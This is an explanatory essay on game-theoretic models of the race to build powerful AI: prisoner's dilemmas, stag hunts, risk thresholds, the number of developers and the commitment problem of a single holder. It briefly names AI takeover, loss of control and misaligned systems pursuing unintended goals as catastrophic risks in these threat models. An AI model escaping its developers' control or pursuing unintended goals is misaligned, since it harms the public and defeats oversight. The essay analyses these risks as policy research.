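# Game theory and the control of powerful AI: races, access and the case for a single holder

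## The basic games and the question of who holds control

Game theory is the study of situations where the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Mathematicians and economists developed it in the 1940s, and military strategists adopted it during the Cold War. More recently, it has become a common way to argue about whether one company, one state, a few rivals or everyone should control powerful artificial intelligence. Each of these actors may gain by holding the technology, but pursuing it, spreading it and concentrating it in one place can all endanger everyone, including whoever holds it.

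A conversation at Davos in January 2026 shows how hard it is for AI developers to slow down, even when they would like to. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were discussing AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei expected AGI within a year or two but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement" with them was very hard to get. He was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work it out if the only competition were between them.

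### Two games

In game theory terms, the two companies are players. A strategy is a player's plan, and each company can choose either racing, which means sacrificing some safety to develop AI as fast as possible, or pacing, which means developing it no faster than safety work can keep up, pausing if necessary. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

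An equilibrium, as just defined, need not be a good outcome. When each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been, they are in a collective-action trap. The textbook section *Collective Action Problems* points out that intelligent agents can reach this outcome even when they act rationally.

Suppose each company ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and most prefers to race while the other paces. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

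| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and also for B because the payoffs are symmetric. Both race and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and joint racing is its only Nash equilibrium.

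Now suppose each company's first choice is joint pacing and its second is winning alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of a system it built in a hurry.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better to race, but if B paces, A does better to pace. Neither strategy is therefore dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The two tables differ only in that the 3 and the 4 have changed places.

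*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In its example, building an arsenal costs 1, and a state that has one while its rival has none can take 2 from the rival. A lone builder therefore gets 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, each gets −1, and if neither builds, each gets 0. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire the weapons is a stag hunt, provided that each side can still retaliate after a first strike. The essay assigns −2 to a lone attacker because of the retaliation, −5 to a state that holds fire while under attack, −4 to each side if both strike, and 0 to each if neither does. Each side would therefore rather hold fire as long as it expects the other to do the same.

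The two games need different remedies. In the building game, a promise to stay unarmed changes nothing, even if the other side believes it, because arming raises a state's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does (1 instead of 0, or −1 instead of −2). A penalty for arming that is larger than 1 would make staying unarmed the dominant strategy for both states. Enforcement means that someone is able to impose this penalty on a state that breaks the agreement.

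In the firing game, neither side has to punish the other. If a state believes the other will hold fire with probability *q*, it expects −5(1 − *q*) from holding fire and −2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) from striking, so holding fire is better whenever *q* is above one third. Each side needs assurance, a good enough reason to believe that the other will refrain. Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, can provide it. For AI, the essay concludes that if the race is a stag hunt, a treaty does not strictly need enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance.

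That part can be very hard, though. If holding fire under attack meant a loss of 50 in the same example instead of 5, each side would have to be about 96% sure that the other would hold fire before it was safe to do the same. To the players, a stag hunt with a ruinous penalty for misplaced trust may look much like a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei has asked for both remedies, assurance and enforcement. For assurance, the plan in his *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. He calls this the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. In November he wanted Congress to provide enforcement because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios piece.

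The two men's remarks at Davos don't reveal which game they are in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called it a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That description also fits companies stuck at the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. Hassabis's answer on another panel doesn't settle the question either. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said "I think so," the newsletter reports, but a player in either game would welcome a pause that bound everyone. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what a company would do if all its rivals had stopped and it alone remained free to carry on. Writers on AI disagree about the answer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while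 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for the stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

### Three traps

Both tables assume two players who are already developing AI and choose at the same time. The broader argument over who should control AI contains at least three traps, and a remedy for one can lead to another.

The race for control is the one from Davos. All the actors race to hold the technology, often because they fear who else might. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Good intentions do not remove the pressure. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company near the front can pull the others towards better safety practice, but he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates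 the field". According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his first call for one. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement, although Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks.

Access to powerful AI can spread without a race. Each person wants a capable AI system, nearly always for harmless ends, and the risk grows with the number of people who have one. If every holder has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1% with a thousand holders and 63% with a million. Amodei raised this worry in a January 2026 essay, describing a world of individuals with a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The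 worry is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

This trap arises from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who chooses. The standard illustration is a shared pasture, which the economist William Forster Lloyd described in 1833 and the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the commons* explains that a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while the group shares the damage. If there are ten herders, and one more cow earns its owner 1 but does 2 in damage to the pasture, the owner bears a tenth of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which every herder has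 the same incentive to add cows and together they ruin the pasture.

A shared pasture is only a loose analogy for AI, because every cow eats grass but almost no holder of an AI system would ever cause a disaster. A limit on access therefore restricts many people who would have done no harm, and anyone arguing for such a limit has to count that loss of freedom against it.

To stop the race or police access, a group can appoint a single holder: one company, state or body that alone controls the most powerful AI. This creates the problem of the unbound holder, because the group hands over power before the holder decides how to use it. Before the handover, a candidate has good reason to promise restraint. Afterwards, it may have a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and then only its own wishes keep it to its word. Game theorists call this a commitment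 problem, in which an actor cannot bind itself now to keep a promise that it will later want to break. The problem arises even if the candidate is sincere, since it may change its mind or its leaders may be replaced.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei's January essay listed AI companies themselves among the risks because of what they control. His critics start from the same point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed the November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large laboratories can absorb but start-ups cannot. Sacks and Karpf want very different things. Neither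 objection shows that pacing is a mistake, but both are reasons to ask who would be stronger after the race slowed.

### Hobbes, Schelling and Hardin

All three traps are older than AI. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power above them live in fear of one another, and that they escape by submitting to a sovereign, who makes no covenant with them in return. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described two armed sides that don't want a war, though either may attack because it suspects the other is about to. This is a stag hunt that fails because neither side is sure the other will cooperate. Schelling also studied commitment as a source of strength, since a party that can limit its own options can make threats and promises that others believe.

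Hardin's essay opens with the nuclear arms race. He quotes an article that described both sides as gaining military power and losing security, a dilemma with "no technical solution", and he extends the idea to pastures, pollution and population. He argues that appeals to conscience would not work. A bank robber treats the bank as if it were a common, and society forbids robbery rather than relying on his sense of responsibility. Hardin's general remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Taxes are another of his examples, since people grumble but pay because they prefer that to a system in which nobody has to. A chief executive who asks for a law to bind his own company along with its rivals is asking for the same kind of enforcement by consent.

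Hardin also foresaw the problem of a holder of control whom nothing binds. He raised the old question of who will watch the watchmen, and said the great challenge of the day was to invent the "corrective feedbacks" that would keep them honest, but he did not say what these would be. State coercion is not the only remedy, and Elinor Ostrom later documented that communities have sometimes looked after a common without it. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum's review of the literature on AI considers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville's (2021) summary of the review, reports that none of the three solves the whole range of problems.

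### What a payoff table leaves open

If the payoffs in the first table are right, it follows that two self-interested companies will race. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about its own table, in which racing is dominant for both sides, but then rejects that ordering. In most serious disputes in this field, the two sides likewise agree on the deduction but disagree about its assumptions.

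A small change in a game's inputs can reverse its conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race over many rounds. In each round, two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get only 1. Unsafe play is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer this outcome to mutual safety, so there is no trap. This game is called Deadlock. The paper then adds a risk, *p*, that an unsafe developer loses everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players 68 × (1 − *p*) each. The unsafe pair is better off until *p* reaches about 13%, and above that the race is a social dilemma. Whether the real risk is above or below such a threshold depends on AI systems and the people who build them, and can't be determined from the payoff table.

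The choice of players matters as much. A payoff table for two companies leaves out everyone else's payoffs. If most of the damage from an accident would fall on outsiders, the companies' own payoffs may form a Deadlock, in which both race and both are content, and the table doesn't show the harm to anyone else. Hardin wanted the agreement of the people affected, and here that is nearly everyone. They would not all want the same thing, because delay also harms people. Amodei, who argues for a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

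## Payoff tables for two rivals: when racing is the rational choice

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two players, such as the United States and China, that each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at intellectual work. In the essay, the race is either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous the technology is.

### A threshold for the risk of disaster

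The winner is the side that finishes its system first. If it keeps control of the system, it uses it to take something from its rival, gaining *W* while the rival loses the same amount. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its system, a disaster in which each side loses *D*. (In the earlier nuclear example, *q* stood for the chance that the other side would hold fire.) If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. If neither builds, both get 0.

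A player's expected payoff, which is the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then:

- 0 if both hold off
- (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if it builds alone
- −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if only its rival builds
- −*qD* if both build, because equal chances of gaining and losing *W* average out to nothing

If the rival holds off, building is better when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* is below the threshold *q*∗ = *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the rival builds, both of the player's options include the same −*qD*, and building is always better, by (1 − *q*)*W*. Below the threshold, a player therefore wants to build whatever its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above the threshold, a player wants to build only if its rival does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

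If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (*W* = 1 and *D* = 9), the threshold is 1/10. With a 5% risk of disaster, the payoffs are:

| *q* = 5% | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **A builds** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

With a 20% risk, they are:

| *q* = 20% | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
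| **A builds** | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

In the first table, both sides build and expect −0.45 each, although each would get 0 if neither built. In the second table, building alone gives −1.00, so a player whose rival holds off does better to hold off too. Joint building is still an equilibrium, because a player whose rival builds expects −1.80 from building and −2.60 from holding off.

Above the threshold, as in the nuclear example, a player also needs to trust its rival before holding off. Given the same payoffs, it should hold off only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. With *D* = 9, that minimum is 90% when the risk is 11%, 44% when the risk is 20%, and 11% when the risk is 50%.

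The essay points out that the penalty for losing doesn't affect the threshold, because the threshold compares a player's payoffs when its rival holds off, and a player can lose only if its rival builds. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust required to hold off. If the penalty is 5 instead of 1, a player facing a 20% risk has to be 71% sure that its rival will hold off before doing the same, up from 44%.

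The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model the threshold is 50% when *W* and *D* are equal, so Ash is right only if winning is better than disaster is bad. A reader of the essay suggested that this could be so for someone who wants the universe's resources used according to their own values, or for a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age. The essay reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. People who agree on a 10% risk can still disagree about whether the game is a stag hunt, because at that risk it is one only if disaster is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good.

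### What the threshold leaves out

In this model, the winner's gain is exactly the loser's loss, so a successful race adds nothing to the two sides' total. The model leaves out cures, economic growth and other benefits that both might enjoy. Suppose a controlled system also brings each side a benefit of 1, whoever builds it. The threshold for a stag hunt then rises from 10% to about 18%. Below 10%, both sides prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and the game becomes the Deadlock described earlier. It is a prisoner's dilemma only between 10% and 18%. Two people can therefore put the same numbers on disaster and still recommend opposite policies, if one expects large shared benefits and the other sees only a struggle for power.

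The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The result changes if the loser's system can cause one too, a point acknowledged in the discussion under the essay. Suppose each system built has the same independent chance *q* of causing a disaster, so that a second builder adds a second chance of one. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, if *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, holding off is better even against a rival who builds. Restraint is then the dominant strategy for both, and the game is a stag hunt only when *q* is between 10% and about 11%.

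People outside the race have their own risk threshold. Suppose a bystander, such as a country with no AI industry, gains 0.1 if the builder keeps control and loses 9 in a disaster. The essay has no such player, and these figures are only illustrative. The bystander gains on average only if 0.1 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 9*q*, so its threshold is 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. At a 5% risk it expects to lose 0.355, while a lone builder expects to gain 0.50. This conflict would exist even without a race, because a company or state with no competitor would still want to go ahead at any risk below 10%, while the bystander would want it to stop at any risk above 1.1%. Putting one actor in charge would therefore end the race without protecting the bystander, unless the bystander also had some say over when to build.

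### When somebody will build anyway

The best outcome in the essay's stag hunt is that nobody builds. Abraham and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*, a smaller positive amount. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

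Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what the report calls a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so accelerating alone raises the expected prize by 2. If *c* is 1, a country gets 6 when both stay at the baseline and 7 when it accelerates alone, so it accelerates. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so neither country gains by leaving the baseline as long as it expects the other to stay there.

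The size of the prize matters here only in proportion to how much speed improves the odds of winning it. If *x* were 0.45, accelerating alone would add only 0.4 to the expected prize, and even a modest *c* would outweigh it. A government that wanted to slow the race could try to reduce the advantage of speed without persuading anyone that AGI is less valuable. Even if both countries cooperate, one still gets AGI first, so an agreement of this kind makes development safer but leaves open who will control the result.

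Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI gives them some interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose first that each country has to stick to one policy. If *p* is the chance that a round passes without AGI, joint restraint is stable when the baseline's interim return exceeds that of accelerating alone by more than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]. Restraint is much easier to sustain while AGI is far off, because the required advantage grows with the chance that AGI arrives in each round. In the example with *c* = 1, the bracket equals 1, so the interim advantage has to be about 0.11 if that chance is 10%, 1 if it is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%.

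The countries can do better if they respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can sustain restraint even when accelerating alone brings higher short-run returns, provided that AGI is unlikely enough in any one round and joint restraint brings higher interim returns than joint acceleration. The strategy fails if a country can't tell that its rival has accelerated. It also fails if both know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both will accelerate in it whatever happened earlier. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

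Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root also models the United States and China, but the hostile option is to sabotage the other side. Cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium of the single game is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. So repetition alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, and its effect depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds.

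Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. The cooperation he has in mind supports non-proliferation. For everyone outside the agreement, this is a very different bargain from the one in the essay. Two states that agree to keep AGI out of other hands reduce the number of holders, but they may well go on building it themselves.

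### A moratorium that still has a winner

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Their model extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier one by allowing disaster to be worse than losing the race.

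A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster does harm of size *C*. *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is to come second. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but works more slowly. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on a parameter for technological uncertainty, σ. A lead or a burst of speed helps less when uncertainty is greater.

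For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which it calls Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which it calls Safe Harmony.

Suppose instead that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy. Once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, because it can probably win without hurrying. The state behind will keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. A symmetric table can't produce this outcome, which counts against the expectation that a rival will follow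 a responsible leader's example.

Safe Harmony is also missing from the essay's basic model, where a player always wants to build if its rival does. The two models differ in what a pause means. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win. With the same figures as before, its chance of beating a racing rival of equal capability falls from 50% to 18%, but if it wins, the result is safe, so its pause lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. When *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

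This also means the moratorium in the title is a race run at full safety. The paper says σ covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them builds it in every version. The result supports the claim that states may prefer a slower and safer contest. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a permanent ban, because no payoff in the model corresponds to one.

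The paper also argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which leaves more room for a moratorium. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but governments have also come to value AI more highly. The thresholds depend on the harm from a disaster relative to the value of the prize, so evidence of growing concern alone can't show whether that ratio has risen or fallen.

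### From one ordering to the other

The models so far calculate payoffs from a few quantities. *Against racing to AGI* instead ranks the outcomes directly, then changes the ranking in three steps, giving a reason for each. Each row below gives one player's payoffs.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
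| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change lowers the value of a joint race. The paper lists several largely separate dangers, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the technology, and preventive war by a state that fears losing. Technical safety work addresses only some of them. A treaty to stop the loser of a race from going to war takes time to negotiate, however good the AI systems are. Speed also hurts the technical work, because doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems.

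The second change lowers the value of racing while the rival holds back, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. A system one step ahead of its rivals may not be enough to dominate them, and a longer lead is hard to keep when a rival can steal the trained model or sabotage the data centre. A sudden acceleration, with AI improving AI, could produce a longer lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

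After these two changes, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the third change produces a stag hunt. It raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers and cooperation might also ease military tensions. A sceptic who thinks an agreement would be partly evaded, or would cost a great deal to verify, can reject this change and keep the value at 3.

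The paper could have reached the same result more directly. Its first change applies the catastrophic risks only to a joint race and leaves the payoff for racing alone at 4, but a country racing alone can also lose control of what it builds or misuse it. If those risks lowered the 4 to below 3, the game would already be a stag hunt, without any assumption about how well cooperation would work. The essay in effect reaches its threshold this way.

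*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. The paper calls that certainty unrealistic. In July 2025, it argued that there was no race to AGI yet, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were open-weight. It also warned that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too.

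### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) starts from the situation that *Against racing to AGI* sets aside, in which two states are already racing and each decides when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. If the system is safe, that state wins a prize *V* and the other gets a share of it, which Tan takes to be close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the disaster *D*.

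If *q* is again the chance of disaster and the follower's share is zero, the leader expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I* and the follower expects −*qD*. A state deploys first if leading is better than following, which means (1 − *q*)*V* > *I*. The term −*qD* is in both payoffs and cancels, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

With *q* = 20%, *V* = 1, *D* = 9 and *I* = 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is −1.1 and the follower's is −1.8. Each state expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more if the other deploys instead. If *D* is 900, the payoffs are −179.3 and −180, and the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this result the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 0.125, above which leading is better than following, to 2.375, above which deploying has a positive expected payoff. A larger *D* raises the upper limit but not the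 lower one, so the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

This model and the stag hunt give the same result once a rival is sure to build, even though a large enough *D* makes restraint stable in the stag hunt. In the essay's second table, a player facing such a rival also chooses −1.80 over −2.60, and *D* cancels in the same way. *D* also cancels in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where both countries incur *c* as soon as either accelerates.

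The two results describe the same cases. If the cost *I* is negligible, the upper limit of the suicide region is the prize at which (1 − *q*)*V* equals *qD*, which is also the condition that defines the essay's threshold, *q*∗. Whenever the prize is inside the suicide region, *q* is above *q*∗ and the essay's game is a stag hunt. Tan describes the bad equilibrium of this game but not the good one, because his comparison has no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys.

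Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows this. He gives waiting a payoff of about 0 in the nuclear standoff, because it preserves the status quo, so the threshold for attacking rises with *D* and deterrence works. He gives waiting a payoff of −*qD* in the AI case, because he assumes that the rival will deploy. He justifies the difference by arguing that nobody could retaliate against a state that had deployed an AGI it controlled. That is a good reason to fear a rival's success, but it does not show that the rival will deploy if it expects restraint in return.

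Tan explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in similar terms. He writes that they model the choice before a race begins, while in his game the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He also accepts that a state would weigh the disaster again and put safety first if monitoring showed its rival to be far from deployment. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shares his premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but concludes from it that states should cooperate, since a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control and would undermine liberal democracy.

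The size of the disaster stops mattering to a state's choice only when the state is certain that its rival will build. Otherwise, the worse the disaster, the less confident the state needs to be that its rival will hold off for restraint to be the better choice. By the trust formula from the essay's payoffs, at a 20% risk, the probability that the rival holds off must be at least 44% when *D* is 9, 4.4% when *D* is 90, and 0.44% when *D* is 900.

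In Tan's favour, the "nobody builds" outcome is fragile. The essay values it at 0, as if the present could continue indefinitely, but a third party might build, or one side might build in secret. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for this work, so even successful deterrence would probably slow development without ending it. The most the two sides can achieve may be a delay of some years.

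A delay can still be worth a lot under Tan's assumptions. In his model the chance of disaster shrinks exponentially with time spent on safety research, so doubling the research time would reduce a 20% risk to 4%. With the figures used above, this would raise the leader's expected payoff from −1.1 to about +0.5. But Tan doesn't compare deploying now with waiting together, and he leaves the value of the option to wait to future research. The lower risk would also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because 4% is below the essay's threshold of 10%. A pause that began on trust alone might then need enforcement.

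Tan's argument about unequal beliefs is harder to answer. If a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, the disaster term no longer cancels out, and it adds *D* times the difference in safety to the incentive to go first. With a difference of five percentage points, this "saviour premium" is 0.45 when *D* is 9 and 45 when *D* is 900. The people most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the keenest to win, if they expect someone else to build the system when they don't. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Two rivals can each believe that their own system would be safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

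The two readings also lead to different advice. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. In a stag hunt, a pause can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each side expects of the other, and an accident that made both sides more afraid would reduce the trust they needed. Tan would rather require whoever deploys first to post a bond, which is forfeited if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to match the harm to both players, and he admits that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. He also proposes sharing the prize. With the figures used here, the follower would need a guaranteed share of about 49%.

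Sharing the prize is the more robust of the two proposals, because a smaller gap between first and second place also weakens the case for racing in the other models. In the RAND formula, sharing reduces *A* − *B*. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 means that a joint pause between two equal states becomes stable when the harm from disaster reaches 0.8 rather than 1.6. But a promise to share faces the commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep it after gaining its decisive advantage.

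## Does having fewer developers make the race safer?

The models discussed so far have two players, usually states. Several companies may also be racing within one country, and a government could reduce their number by approving mergers, restricting licences or funding a single project. Much of the formal work on whether this would make the race safer builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which includes the number of competitors as a variable.

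### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues call the same quantity *W*.

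Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capability, and A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety *s* and B stays behind, A wins and B's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To overtake, B has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ. B then wins, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The paper gives the same rule.

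With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, A chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, A can raise its safety to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. B could still win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but its expected utility would be 0.3, the same as from staying behind (0.5 × 0.6). At an enmity of 0.2 or less, A can take every precaution.

In this equilibrium B never builds anything. The danger comes entirely from the more capable team, which would like to be careful but has to stay far enough ahead that B doesn't try to overtake it.

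### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
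|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When the teams know nothing, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but the team bears that risk only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the expected loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, so each is more careless. When the teams know everything, adding teams increases the danger by shrinking the leader's average lead, which is µ/(*n* + 1), or a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five.

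Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safer when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a leader that knows every team's capability takes risks when the runner-up is close. Teams without this information can't adjust their safety in these ways. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so information can't help teams monitor an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may also make agreements harder to reach.

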